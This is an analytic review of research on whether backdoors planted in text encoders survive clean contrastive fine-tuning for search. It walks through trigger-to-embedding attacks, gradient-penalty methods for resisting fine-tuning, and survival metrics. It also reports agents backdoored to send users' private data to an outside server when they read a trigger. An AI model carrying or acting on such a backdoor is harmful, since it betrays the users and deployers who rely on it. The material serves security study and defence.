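# Whether backdoors planted in text encoders survive contrastive fine-tuning for retrieval

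## How an encoder becomes a retriever, and what a planted trigger does

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the text's embedding. A well-trained encoder gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, which makes it useful for search. A dense retriever embeds the user's query, compares the result with the embeddings of the documents in a collection, and returns the closest matches. Few organisations train an encoder from scratch. Most download one that somebody else has published and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data.

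The publisher may have tampered with the encoder. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a feature of the text such as its style. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as a clean one, so the usual quality checks don't detect the backdoor. If an honest organisation then fine-tunes the encoder on data no attacker has touched, the backdoor might survive intact, weaken or disappear.

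Suppose a team wants to search its company's technical documentation. It downloads a public encoder and trains it on pairs collected from old support tickets, each made of a customer's question and the page that answered it. It then runs every page of the documentation through the trained model, stores the resulting vectors and puts the search engine online. The team's own data are clean, so any backdoor would have come from the downloaded encoder.

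### From text to ranking

An encoder splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each, taking the surrounding tokens into account. Search needs a single vector for the whole text, so a pooling step reduces these to one. First-token pooling keeps only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, while mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses first-token pooling for its influential retriever DPR, which represents each text by 768 numbers. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses mean pooling for E5, a family of general-purpose embedding models. Someone who tampers with a raw encoder may not know which method the people building the retriever will choose, and a backdoor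 built into the first token's vector may be weaker in the average.

The team also has to decide whether queries and documents go through the same network. DPR uses two separate copies of BERT, Google's pretrained language model, one for questions and one for passages. E5 uses one shared network and marks each text's role by putting the word "query" or "passage" in front of it. If the team follows DPR and starts both copies from the same backdoored download, both have the backdoor at first, but their weights diverge because one trains only on queries and the other only on documents. In a shared encoder, every training step changes how the network encodes both queries and documents.

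To score a document against a query, the retriever takes either the inner product of their embeddings (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) or their cosine similarity, which is the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one. Neither calculation needs the document's text at search time, so the team can embed the whole collection in advance, as Karpukhin and colleagues did for 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. When a question arrives, the system embeds only the question and looks up its nearest neighbours. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this design with the cross-encoder, a model that reads query and document together as one text. Cross-encoders judge relevance better, but they are far too slow to run over a whole collection for every query.

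Stored embeddings are out of date as soon as the document encoder changes, so the team has to re-encode its pages after training. If a backdoor's trigger used to pull a query's embedding towards that of one particular page, both embeddings shift slightly after fine-tuning, and the attack works only if they still end up close together.

### The training objective

Most dense retrievers learn from a contrastive loss, which pulls a query towards its matching document and pushes it away from others. The usual form is InfoNCE. For the *i*-th training pair it is

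$$
L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(q_i, d_i^+)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(s(q_i, d_i^+)/\tau\big) + \sum_{d \in N_i} \exp\big(s(q_i, d)/\tau\big)}
$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $d_i^+$ is the document that matches it, and $N_i$ is a set of wrong documents, called negatives. The function $s$ gives the similarity of two texts' embeddings, exp is the exponential function, and log is the natural logarithm. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity. The fraction is a probability, equal to the right document's share of the total weight. The loss is zero only when that share is 1, and training lowers the average of $L_i$ over many pairs.

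A small calculation shows what the temperature does. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.01. Let the right page have a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the query, and let a single wrong page have 0.78. Dividing by 0.01 turns the gap of 0.02 into a gap of 2, so the right page gets exp(2), or about 7.4, times the weight of the wrong one. Its probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. At a temperature of 1 the same two pages would come out almost even, at 0.505 against 0.495. (DPR's loss has no temperature, but it uses raw inner products, which can grow much larger than a cosine.)

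Every text in the formula comes from the training data. The team doesn't know the trigger, and if it is a rare string, it probably doesn't appear in their tickets or manuals. In that case, no term of the loss measures the encoder's response to the trigger, but fine-tuning still changes the weights that produce that response.

The easiest source of negatives is the batch, the group of pairs that the computer processes together. An in-batch negative is a document that matches some other query in the batch, so a batch of *B* pairs supplies *B* − 1 wrong documents for each query with almost no extra computation. Karpukhin and colleagues used batches of 128, and Wang and colleagues used batches of 32,768 for the large first stage of E5's training.

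Most in-batch negatives are easy to reject, such as a page about invoices when the question is about a pump valve. A hard negative is a wrong document chosen because it resembles the right one, such as the page for a different model of the same valve. DPR adds one per question, taken from the top results of BM25, a classical keyword-matching method, after discarding passages that contain the answer. More elaborate methods refresh the hard negatives during training, using documents that the retriever currently ranks too high. Zhao and colleagues warn that some hard negatives may be relevant documents that nobody labelled.

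Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the scores or embeddings of a teacher, which in retrieval is often a cross-encoder. Both models score the same candidate documents for a query, their scores are converted into probabilities, and the loss grows as the student's probabilities move further from the teacher's. E5's second training stage measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and minimises it together with a weighted InfoNCE term, using seven hard negatives per query.

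All of this counts as clean fine-tuning if no attacker has interfered with the data, but the amount of training varies widely. DPR beat BM25 on one benchmark's development questions after training on only 1,000 examples. E5's first stage ran for 20,000 steps over about 270 million text pairs, and its second stage used much smaller datasets and a learning rate ten times lower. A backdoor that survives training on 1,000 examples might not survive E5's training, so a finding that a backdoor "survives fine-tuning" means little without the number of steps, the learning rate and the data.

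### Three ways in

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to plant a backdoor, which is to train the model on two sets of examples at once. One set pairs ordinary inputs with ordinary outputs, and the other pairs inputs containing the trigger with the attacker's output. The documentation team mainly needs to know when this training happened.

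An attacker may have planted the backdoor before any retrieval training, by altering a general-purpose encoder and republishing it without knowing what anyone would build on it. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes such an attack on image encoders. Its loss has one term that pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards the embedding of a reference image, a second that keeps the reference image's embedding where the clean encoder put it, and a third that does the same for ordinary images. Anything built on the encoder then tends to treat a triggered image like the reference. The documentation team's situation differs greatly because the team's contrastive training changes the encoder itself, whereas Jia and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a small classifier on its output.

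The attacker may instead plant the backdoor in a finished retriever, a model that already searches well. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies this case. The attacker adds a second InfoNCE loss to the normal one used for retrieval. The second loss applies to queries that contain the trigger, and a document the attacker chose replaces the correct one. In the targeted version, that document is always the same existing encyclopaedia passage about Pavia Cathedral, and the attacker doesn't have to add or edit anything in the victim's collection. In the untargeted version, the loss promotes passages that the original retriever ranked near the bottom, so triggered searches return poor evidence. In the paper's main scenario, the victim deploys the model unchanged, whereas the documentation team would first adapt it to its own tickets and pages.

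The third route is to poison the retrieval training data. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced grammatical errors into both the query and its matching passage in a portion of the training pairs. The pairs remained correct matches, so a check for wrong labels would find nothing. The retriever learned from these pairs to associate ungrammatical queries with ungrammatical passages. The attacker then adds their own ungrammatical passages to the collection, and a user's accidental errors in a query are enough to retrieve them. The errors therefore act as a trigger in both the query and the passage, whereas Xu and colleagues put their trigger only in the query.

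The question of survival arises only when clean training follows the attack, as it does when an attacker plants a backdoor before retrieval training or in a finished retriever that is later fine-tuned. When the attacker poisons the retrieval training data instead, the training itself plants the backdoor. A high success rate for Long and colleagues' method therefore shows that contrastive training can install a backdoor, but not whether contrastive training on clean data would remove one. The question would apply if the team downloaded a retriever poisoned this way and fine-tuned it on clean tickets, because the team would then be adapting a finished retriever.

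### Measuring survival

The natural measure of a targeted backdoor is the attack success rate in the top *k*, the share of triggered queries for which the attacker's document appears among the first *k* results. Xu and colleagues test their retriever with a search agent, a language model that may search several times before it answers. They record a "target hit" if the document appears in the top three in any round, which is more lenient than testing a single search because each extra round is another chance. They also report a stricter figure that requires a hit in every round.

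An untargeted backdoor doesn't promote a chosen document, so researchers measure its effect with the clean–trigger gap, the difference in a quality score between the same questions without and with the trigger. The score can measure the ranking itself, such as the share of questions with an answer in the top *k* results. Xu and colleagues instead use F1, which here measures how well the agent's final answer matches the reference answer. F1 understates the damage to retrieval whenever the language model can answer without the retrieved documents. The gap can also shrink without any improvement on triggered questions. If a backdoored retriever scores 54 on clean questions and 26 on triggered ones before fine-tuning, and 46 and 26 afterward, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 20 only because the retriever got worse on clean questions. Researchers therefore need to report both scores.

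Neither measure means much without a control, which is a clean encoder given the same triggered text. Jia and colleagues included one, and in one setting their clean classifier put 46% of triggered images in the attacker's class because that class was the most common in the dataset. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, found higher rates in text classification. When the trigger was a literary style, such as a sentence rewritten as poetry, classifiers that had never seen a poisoned example gave the attacker's label 79 to 91% of the time. Rewriting had changed the meaning of some sentences and made others so unlike the training data that the classifier got them wrong. Shen and colleagues therefore subtract the clean model's rate from the backdoored model's and call the result the attack success rate difference.

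For a targeted attack on retrieval, the control should be close to zero, because a clean retriever has little reason to return one arbitrary page from a large collection unless the trigger happens to be related to that page. For an untargeted attack, a stray word or grammatical slip can hurt any retriever a little, and the clean–trigger gap includes that harm as well as the backdoor's effect. In their main untargeted comparison, Xu and colleagues scored the original retriever only on unmodified questions, so their gaps for inserted triggers include any effect of the insertion itself. They do have a proper control for 90 questions that naturally contain the trigger word "author", since both retrievers get identical text.

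Survival can then be written as a ratio:

$$
\text{survival} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{before}}}
$$

$A$ is the backdoored model's attack success rate, measured before and after clean fine-tuning, and $C$ is the control's rate at the same stage. The control for the second measurement should be a clean encoder that has gone through the same fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may change how a clean model handles odd text.

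Suppose the documentation team's encoder has a success rate of 96% before training and 40% after, and the control is 2% both times. Survival is (40 − 2)/(96 − 2), or about 40%. Ignoring the control would give 42%, which is nearly the same. But if the control were 30%, survival would be only 10/66, or about 15%, because a clean model would account for most of the 40% success rate after training. For untargeted backdoors, the same ratio works with clean–trigger gaps in place of success rates.

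Like the success rate it is based on, the ratio shows only whether a document reached the top *k*, not by how much. Suppose triggered queries have a similarity of 0.90 with the attacker's page, and a legitimate page needs 0.70 to reach the top ten. If fine-tuning lowers the first figure to 0.75, the attack still succeeds every time and survival is 100%, although the attacker has lost three quarters of the margin. A little more training could then reduce the rate from 100% to zero. Reporting several values of *k*, or the similarities themselves, would show the decline earlier.

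## The case that planted triggers survive

Before publishing an encoder, an attacker trains it to give every text that contains the trigger roughly the same embedding, regardless of the rest of the text. The argument for survival is that fine-tuning on the documentation team's tickets and manual pages never corrects this response, because they don't contain the trigger. The encoder also already works, so its weights need to change only slightly. Texts with the trigger should therefore stay in the same region of embedding space, and whatever the team builds on those embeddings inherits the backdoor.

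The inheritance argument rests on three claims: an attacker can plant such a mapping without degrading the encoder, training on clean data does not alter the mapping, and ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights too little to break it. Researchers have confirmed the first claim several times. They have tested the other two much less, and mostly on classifiers, which sort texts into a few categories.

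### Tying a trigger to an embedding

Earlier attacks on pretrained language models tied the trigger to a label such as "negative", so they worked only if the victim's task had that label. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, tied the trigger to an output vector instead. They made two copies of BERT and froze one as a reference. They trained the other to match the reference on ordinary text, but to replace the first token's usual vector with a fixed one, called a predefined output representation, whenever the text contained a trigger. One of these fixed vectors had −1 in every coordinate. The attacker can't know in advance which label a vector will produce, because that depends on the classifier the victim trains, but texts with the same trigger should all get the same label.

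Shen, Ji and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored BERT on twelve classification datasets, including product reviews, abusive posts, spam and news topics, usually with 8,000 training examples. Their main measure is the number of copies of the trigger needed to change the classifier's answer. For five short tokens such as "cf", the average was between 1.0 and 1.5 on seven datasets of reviews and online posts, but 5.0 and 6.2 on two spam datasets. Longer texts generally need more copies, but length doesn't fully explain the difference, since the emails in one of the spam datasets are barely longer on average than the film reviews in another dataset, which needed an average of only 1.5 copies.

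They report success rates in only one comparison, which used six mathematical symbols as triggers. After fine-tuning, a symbol at the start of the text succeeded 60 to 99% of the time, averaging 78%. NeuBA, a rival method that also ties triggers to fixed vectors, averaged 31 to 36% in three versions. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) later found an even lower rate for NeuBA in *UOR*. On one film-review task, its triggers succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 10% on a clean model. Tying a trigger to a fixed vector therefore doesn't guarantee that it survives, though these figures don't show whether NeuBA's triggers faded during fine-tuning or were weak from the start.

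Shen, Ji and colleagues attacked a classifier that uses mean pooling by planting triggers that act on the average of the token embeddings. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, 1.0 to 1.3 copies of a trigger were enough to activate the backdoor. They also put one trigger for each pooling method into the same encoder, and both still worked. Mean pooling alone therefore does not protect against an attacker who has planned for it.

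Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, planted a backdoor by corrupting the task BERT learns from, which is predicting hidden words in a text. They continued this training on Wikipedia text, but in sentences with a trigger they replaced the correct answer with a random word. The encoder learned to represent triggered sentences wrongly, without the attacker choosing a vector for them. The researchers then fine-tuned the encoder on ten tasks: eight from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, plus question answering and named-entity recognition.

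The attack is untargeted, so the results are reported as losses in quality instead of success rates. On triggered film reviews, the backdoored classifier was right 51% of the time, while a clean classifier given triggered text was right 92% of the time. On an inference task with three possible answers, the figures were 33% and 84%. Both backdoored models did about as well as guessing. The attack did less damage on the GLUE task closest to search, which is rating how similar two sentences are. The correlation with human scores fell from about 88 to between 60 and 69, where 100 is perfect agreement.

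The study tested the clean models on triggered text as well, a control that an untargeted attack needs. On the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the clean model's score fell from 54 on ordinary sentences to 32 on triggered ones, because a nonsense token makes a sentence look ungrammatical. The backdoored model scored 0, so more than a third of the apparent damage was unrelated to the backdoor.

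Chen, Meng and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden word with its antonym. This version did not carry over to the eight GLUE tasks, where the largest loss was about 4%. They suggest that antonyms appear in similar contexts to the original words, so the training barely changed how the encoder represents a sentence. If so, a planted behaviour carries over to a downstream model only when it moves the embedding far enough to change the model's decisions. Oddly, the antonym version scored 55 on grammaticality, although the trigger alone had cut the clean model's score to 32, so the experiment is worth repeating.

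Fixed vectors have a different weakness for the attacker, because several may end up in the same category after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues instead learned the vectors during training. They put clean texts in one group and the texts containing each trigger in another, then used a contrastive loss to pull each group together and push the groups apart. A second loss kept clean texts where a clean encoder would put them. They then fine-tuned the backdoored BERT on eleven classification tasks. The table gives the share of triggered texts that received the trigger's usual label, averaged over triggers, next to the same measure for a clean model.

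| Task | Training texts | Backdoored (%) | Clean (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lingspam (spam) | 2,603 | 93 | 1 | 92 |
| HateSpeech (abuse) | 7,074 | 100 | 76 | 24 |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | 8,544 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 22,500 | 100 | 7 | 93 |
| Enron (spam) | 24,944 | 65 | 2 | 63 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 60,614 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Twitter (abuse) | 69,632 | 99 | 8 | 91 |
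| AG News (topics) | 108,000 | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| Yahoo (topics) | 126,000 | 56 | 4 | 52 |
| DBpedia (topics) | 504,000 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 585,000 | 95 | 10 | 85 |

On most tasks the backdoor clearly survived. The apparently perfect HateSpeech result is weaker evidence, because a clean model already scored 76%. Du and colleagues also tested older attacks that had tied the trigger to a label in one sentiment dataset, and most of these did badly on other tasks, even on another sentiment dataset. This supports the inheritance argument's focus on embeddings and makes embedding-based attacks the relevant ones for search, since a retriever has no labels to which an attacker could tie a trigger.

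These percentages are not survival ratios, because a raw encoder has no classification labels and so has no success rate from before fine-tuning to compare them with. Classification is also an easier test for a backdoor to pass than retrieval. With two categories, the attack works as long as the embeddings of triggered texts stay on the attacker's side of a single boundary, and they can move a long way without crossing it. In a retriever, the same movement could push the attacker's document out of the top ten.

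### Planting the mapping with a contrastive loss

Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Apple of Sodom*, used contrastive training to plant a backdoor in sentence embeddings. Their method, BadCSE, trains a clean BERT to produce better sentence embeddings. The supervised version uses 275,603 examples, each with a sentence, a second sentence that follows from it (the match) and a third that contradicts it (the hard negative).

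The attacker adds triggered versions of 10% of the examples. In the targeted attack, every triggered sentence is matched with the same enthusiastic remark about a documentary, and its true match becomes the negative, so the loss pulls the sentence towards the remark and away from its own meaning. In the untargeted attack, training pulls each triggered sentence towards the embedding of its clean version with the sign of every coordinate reversed.

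The backdoor had little effect on how the model handled ordinary sentences. On STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs that people have scored for similarity, the targeted model scored 86.1, against 86.3 for a clean model trained the same way. Chen, Xin and colleagues report that the targeted attack succeeded 97.34% of the time on STS-B and 98.05% on SICK-R, a similar benchmark. In the unsupervised version, which needs no labelled pairs, the rates were 91.58% and 93.81%.

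These BadCSE figures describe the encoder immediately after the attack, before any downstream training. The study's downstream "fine-tuning" only trained a logistic-regression classifier on frozen embeddings. Because the encoder was never updated, every triggered sentence kept the same embedding and the mapping could not fade. Jia and colleagues' study of their attack on image encoders had the same limitation.

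The success rates on the two similarity benchmarks aren't the share of triggered sentences that reached the target. Chen, Xin and colleagues describe them in one place as the similarity between the triggered text and the target sentence. Elsewhere they define them as a Spearman correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores put items in the same order, over pairs that all have the same correct score of 5. A rank correlation is undefined when one set of scores never varies, so the figures are probably some kind of average similarity. They suggest that triggered sentences landed close to the target, but they can't be compared directly with a top-*k* success rate.

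The tests on frozen embeddings covered six classification tasks. In the supervised version, the targeted attack succeeded 91% of the time on average. It did worst, at 57%, when the classifier had to separate subjective from objective sentences. The classifier was unsure about the target sentence in that task, so triggered sentences that landed near it could fall on either side of the boundary. Chen, Xin and colleagues conclude that BadCSE resists downstream fine-tuning, but their experiments tested where a new classifier draws its boundary while the encoder stayed frozen. They can't support that conclusion for an encoder whose weights change, as the documentation team's would.

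BadCSE is still good evidence that backdoors can be planted. It shows that the kind of loss used to train retrievers can tie a trigger to a chosen place in embedding space while only slightly reducing ordinary performance.

### Whether clean data leave the trigger alone

The claim that clean data lack the trigger is nearly true by design for a rare string such as "cf". Shen, Ji and colleagues also tested triggers that do appear in clean data. They planted nine ordinary English words as triggers, then fine-tuned on 8,000 Amazon reviews in which each word occurred between 128 and 40,124 times. The most common word, "the", needed the fewest copies to activate the backdoor, 1.7 on average, while the rarest, "useful", needed 3.5. This is the opposite of what we would expect if clean occurrences erased a backdoor.

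The explanation is that the backdoored encoder had learned to produce the planted vector only when "the" appeared unusually often. The clean reviews were full of the word but rarely repeated it enough to activate the backdoor. The inheritance argument therefore doesn't need to assume that clean data never contain the trigger word, as long as the data rarely activate the backdoor.

Fine-tuning generally weakened triggers more when the words mattered to the task. After the model was fine-tuned on reviews to classify sentiment, it took 14.8 copies of "bad" or 8.4 of "great" to change its answer, compared with 2.1 to 4.3 copies for three words with no sentiment. Shen, Ji and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes how the model handles words it relies on, but not most others. "Disappointed" was an exception, needing only 2.6 copies. Among the sentiment words, the more frequent ones generally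 lost more of their effect.

A sentiment classifier can ignore most of the words in a review, but the documentation team's retriever has to use product names, part numbers and error codes, and distinguish installing something from removing it. These experiments on classifiers can't establish whether the pattern carries over to retrievers. If it does, an ordinary word would be a less durable trigger in a retriever than in a sentiment classifier, because more words affect the ranking. A meaningless string would keep its advantage, because the retriever would learn nothing about it from the team's data.

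### How much fine-tuning is too much

The remaining claim is that fine-tuning changes the weights too little to break the mapping. Shen, Ji and colleagues tested this indirectly by fine-tuning one encoder with nine triggers on different amounts of clean data, from 1,000 to 512,000 Amazon reviews. With small datasets, most triggers worked as well as before. Most began to weaken at around 128,000 reviews, some severely, and the researchers considered the attack neutralised at 512,000.

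Repeated training on the same data had a much smaller effect. In a run of 25 epochs (complete passes through the training set), the number of copies most triggers needed rose during the early epochs and then levelled off. Shen, Ji and colleagues argue that once the model has learned a dataset, further passes barely change it, whereas new examples continue to do so. A backdoor's survival may therefore depend more on the number of distinct training examples than on the number of steps.

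They defend the attack's realism by noting that most classification datasets on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models and datasets, have fewer than 100,000 examples. This defence is weaker for search because E5's first training stage used more than 500 times as many examples as the run that neutralised the attack. The documentation team's few thousand tickets, however, would fall well inside the range where triggers survived. Both comparisons give only a rough idea of what to expect, since contrastive training on pairs differs from sentiment classification.

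Half a million examples isn't a general threshold. Du and colleagues reimplemented two versions of the predefined vectors from Shen, Ji and colleagues, then fine-tuned those encoders on the same tasks they used for their own. On Yelp, with 585,000 training reviews, the older triggers still succeeded 99.6% and 97.2% of the time, against 10% for a clean model. On DBpedia, with 504,000 texts, they succeeded only 54% and 66% of the time.

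The studies may disagree partly because they measured survival differently. Du and colleagues inserted several copies of a trigger into each text and counted successes, while Shen, Ji and colleagues counted the copies needed for the trigger to work. A trigger that needed more copies after fine-tuning would look weaker on the second measure but could still score well on the first. The triggers and tasks also differed. Together, the two studies support the conclusion that backdoors often survive fine-tuning on thousands of examples and sometimes survive hundreds of thousands, with large differences between triggers and tasks.

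### Code models and agents

*Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* (2026) extends the argument to code encoders, which turn source code into embeddings as text encoders do for prose. The attacker releases a poisoned encoder, and users fine-tune it on their own clean datasets. Across three pretrained models and three software-engineering tasks, the average attack success rate reached up to 91.62%, while ordinary performance fell by 1.26%. The study covers every step of the inheritance argument, from a poisoned encoder through clean fine-tuning to a working attack, in a close relative of a text encoder. However, 91.62% is the high end of the results and doesn't show how much weaker the attack was elsewhere.

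Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested a much less closely related case, AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools or operating a web browser. When a trigger appeared in what the agent read, the backdoor made it send private user data to an outside server. They fine-tuned agents on data in which 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned, then on clean data only.

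In the tool-using tests, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after training on clean datasets of roughly 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. The agents at first got better at their legitimate tasks, so the backdoor didn't survive merely because the training left the weights unchanged. In the browser tests, the clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned training set, with the poisoned examples removed. The attack success rate stayed at 100% even after training on thousands of clean examples, although practising correct behaviour in the situations where the agent had learned the attack should have helped erase the backdoor.

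Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks. They started with an agent trained on 5% poisoned data and gave it 200 clean tasks. Over three epochs, its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. No trigger appeared during this training, so the agent was never penalized for leaking data. A trigger would not have changed that, because the reward depended only on finishing the task, and an agent could leak the data and still finish.

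These results strongly support the claim that clean training can improve a model and leave an unseen trigger untouched, but they are weaker evidence about search. The agents in the clean fine-tuning tests were generative models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, and they learned to produce a particular action, whereas a retriever has to preserve distances between embeddings. They had also trained on far more poisoned data than the 10% BadCSE used, so their backdoors may have been able to weaken more before the success rate changed.

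## The case that fine-tuning weakens or erases them

A backdoor can fade during clean fine-tuning because training that never activates it neither penalises nor rewards it. The weights that send a triggered text to the attacker's chosen embedding also encode every ordinary text, so they change when the documentation team trains on its tickets. If a change happens to weaken the trigger's effect, that weakening doesn't raise the training loss, so nothing pushes the weights back.

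Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting: a network that learns one task and then another gets worse at the first, because the new training overwrites weights the old task depended on. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, applied the idea to backdoors. Let $L_P$ be a loss that is low when the backdoor works, $L_{FT}$ the victim's fine-tuning loss, $\theta$ the weights and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of fine-tuning changes the backdoor's loss by

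$$
L_P(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{FT}) - L_P(\theta) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}
$$

∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients oppose each other, their dot product is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the backdoor works less well. If they are perpendicular, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged to a first approximation.

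The approximation omits a term proportional to the square of the learning rate. That term matters for a well-planted backdoor because thorough training leaves the weights near a minimum of $L_P$, where the gradient is almost zero. Small movements from there can raise the loss or leave it unchanged, but they can't lower it. Drift therefore tends to weaken the backdoor, although the damage may take many steps or a high learning rate to show.

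Retrieval training may also cause more drift than classification does. A two-class classifier only has to separate texts into two groups, and its newly added output layer can do part of that. In a contrastive batch of 128 pairs, the loss depends on all 128 × 128 = 16,384 similarities between queries and documents, so the encoder has to rearrange texts relative to one another. A raw encoder such as BERT has to change a lot, because it wasn't originally trained to produce comparable embeddings of whole texts. Retrieval training can also use far more data, as E5's first stage did. This part of the argument is an inference from how the losses work, not a measured result.

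### What plain poisoning lost

Before the attacks that tie a trigger to an embedding, Kurita and colleagues used BERT to tie rare tokens such as "cf" to a label. In the basic version of their attack, the attacker trains on a dataset in which half the examples contain a trigger, publishes the weights, and lets the victim fine-tune them on clean data. In some experiments the attacker had the victim's own dataset, and in others only reviews from another source.

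The table shows the share of triggered negative film reviews that the victim's classifier labeled positive. Standard fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32, and the harsher version used 0.00005 and batches of 8. The last column shows results for the researchers' improved attack.

| Attacker's data | Plain, standard (%) | Plain, harsher (%) | Improved, harsher (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
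| Victim's own dataset | 100 | 39.5 | 63.1 |
| IMDb reviews | 14.5 | 10.3 | 52.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 100 | 25.5 | 50.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 100 | 14.7 | 55.8 |
| None (clean model) | 4.2 | 6.3 | – |

Under standard fine-tuning, a change of domain did not hurt the attack in two cases but ruined it in the third, IMDb. The IMDb result is weak evidence of forgetting because that model also classified only 83% of ordinary reviews correctly, ten points below a clean model. The poisoning may have damaged the encoder, but there are no success rates from before fine-tuning to check this. The domain effect was milder on abusive posts, where plain poisoning succeeded 99% of the time with the victim's dataset and 74 to 80% with other data, compared with 7% for a clean model.

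The harsher setting is stronger evidence that fine-tuning weakens backdoors. With the clean model's rate subtracted, the backdoor's effect fell from 96 points to 33 with the victim's own dataset, and from 96 to 8 with Amazon reviews. A clean model lost only two points of accuracy. When Kurita and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time, using the improved attack, the higher learning rate alone cut the attack's success from 100% to 65%. The smaller batch, which means four times as many steps, left it at 99.7%. That fits Shen, Ji and colleagues' later finding that extra passes over the same data do little to weaken a backdoor.

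The improved attack, RIPPLES, has two parts. One adds a penalty to the attacker's loss:

$$
L_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\big(0, \, -\nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}\big)
$$

The penalty is positive exactly when a fine-tuning step would weaken the backdoor, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. It leads the attacker to weights where the two objectives don't conflict. The attacker doesn't have the victim's loss but can use a loss on similar data instead. The other part of the attack replaces the trigger's input vector with the average vector of ten words typical of the target class. Used alone, this replacement gave only 30 to 39% under the harsher setting.

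The penalty alone was unreliable. With Yelp and Amazon data, it did worse than plain poisoning under the harsher setting, at 14% and 10%. Only the combination kept at least half its effect in all the film-review tests. Forgetting was therefore a real obstacle for attackers in 2020, though they could partly plan around it.

### Contrastive fine-tuning of image–text models

Classifiers can't show what a contrastive loss does to a backdoor. The closest well-studied case is CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, which works much like a dense retriever. One encoder embeds images, another embeds captions, and a contrastive loss with in-batch negatives pulls each image towards its own caption. To classify an image, the model embeds a caption for each possible class and picks the one nearest the image, which amounts to a search over a very small collection.

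In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on three million image–caption pairs, 1,500 of which they had poisoned. Each poisoned image had a small patch of random noise and a caption about a banana. When test photographs had the patch, the model labelled 99.94% of them as bananas, out of 1,000 possible classes. After ten epochs of fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs with the original contrastive loss, the rate was still 99.8%.

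Adding a within-modality loss, which compares images with images and texts with texts, gave a very different result. For each image, this loss pulls the embedding towards that of an altered copy, such as one with distorted colours, and pushes it away from those of other images. It does the same for captions. The backdoor's success rate fell to 10.46%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 19.06% to 18.10%. Using the within-modality loss alone reduced the success rate to 0.9% but cut accuracy to 13.05%, because that loss doesn't keep images aligned with captions.

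Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *BadCLIP* that ordinary contrastive training can weaken a backdoor, although the evidence above suggests it is useless. They planted backdoors in OpenAI's published CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs, with either the contrastive loss alone or CleanCLIP's combined loss. The table lists their results under those of Bansal and colleagues, who planted the backdoor while training from scratch.

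| How planted | Trigger | Before (%) | Contrastive loss only (%) | With within-modality loss (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From scratch | Noise patch | 99.9 | 99.8 | 10.5 |
| From scratch | Noise over whole image | 99.5 | 99.0 | 9.8 |
| From scratch | Slight warping | 99.2 | 98.0 | 0.1 |
| From scratch | Patch, true captions | 83.6 | 70.1 | 11.1 |
| By fine-tuning | Noise patch | 96.3 | 64.5 | 17.1 |
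| By fine-tuning | Noise over whole image | 97.7 | 57.9 | 18.4 |
| By fine-tuning | Wave pattern | 80.4 | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| By fine-tuning | Pattern fitted to each image | 50.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| By fine-tuning | BadCLIP | 98.8 | 92.5 | 89.6 |

Taking the control as zero, survival under the ordinary loss was about 67% for the noise patch and 8% for the pattern fitted to each image. This is direct evidence that contrastive training with no special defence can weaken a backdoor. The model also lost 4.5 points of accuracy, about the same as an unpoisoned CLIP. A backdoor planted in a short fine-tuning run may be shallower than one learned over the whole of training, which would explain the gap between the two studies. But the models and the fine-tuning runs also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish that this is the cause.

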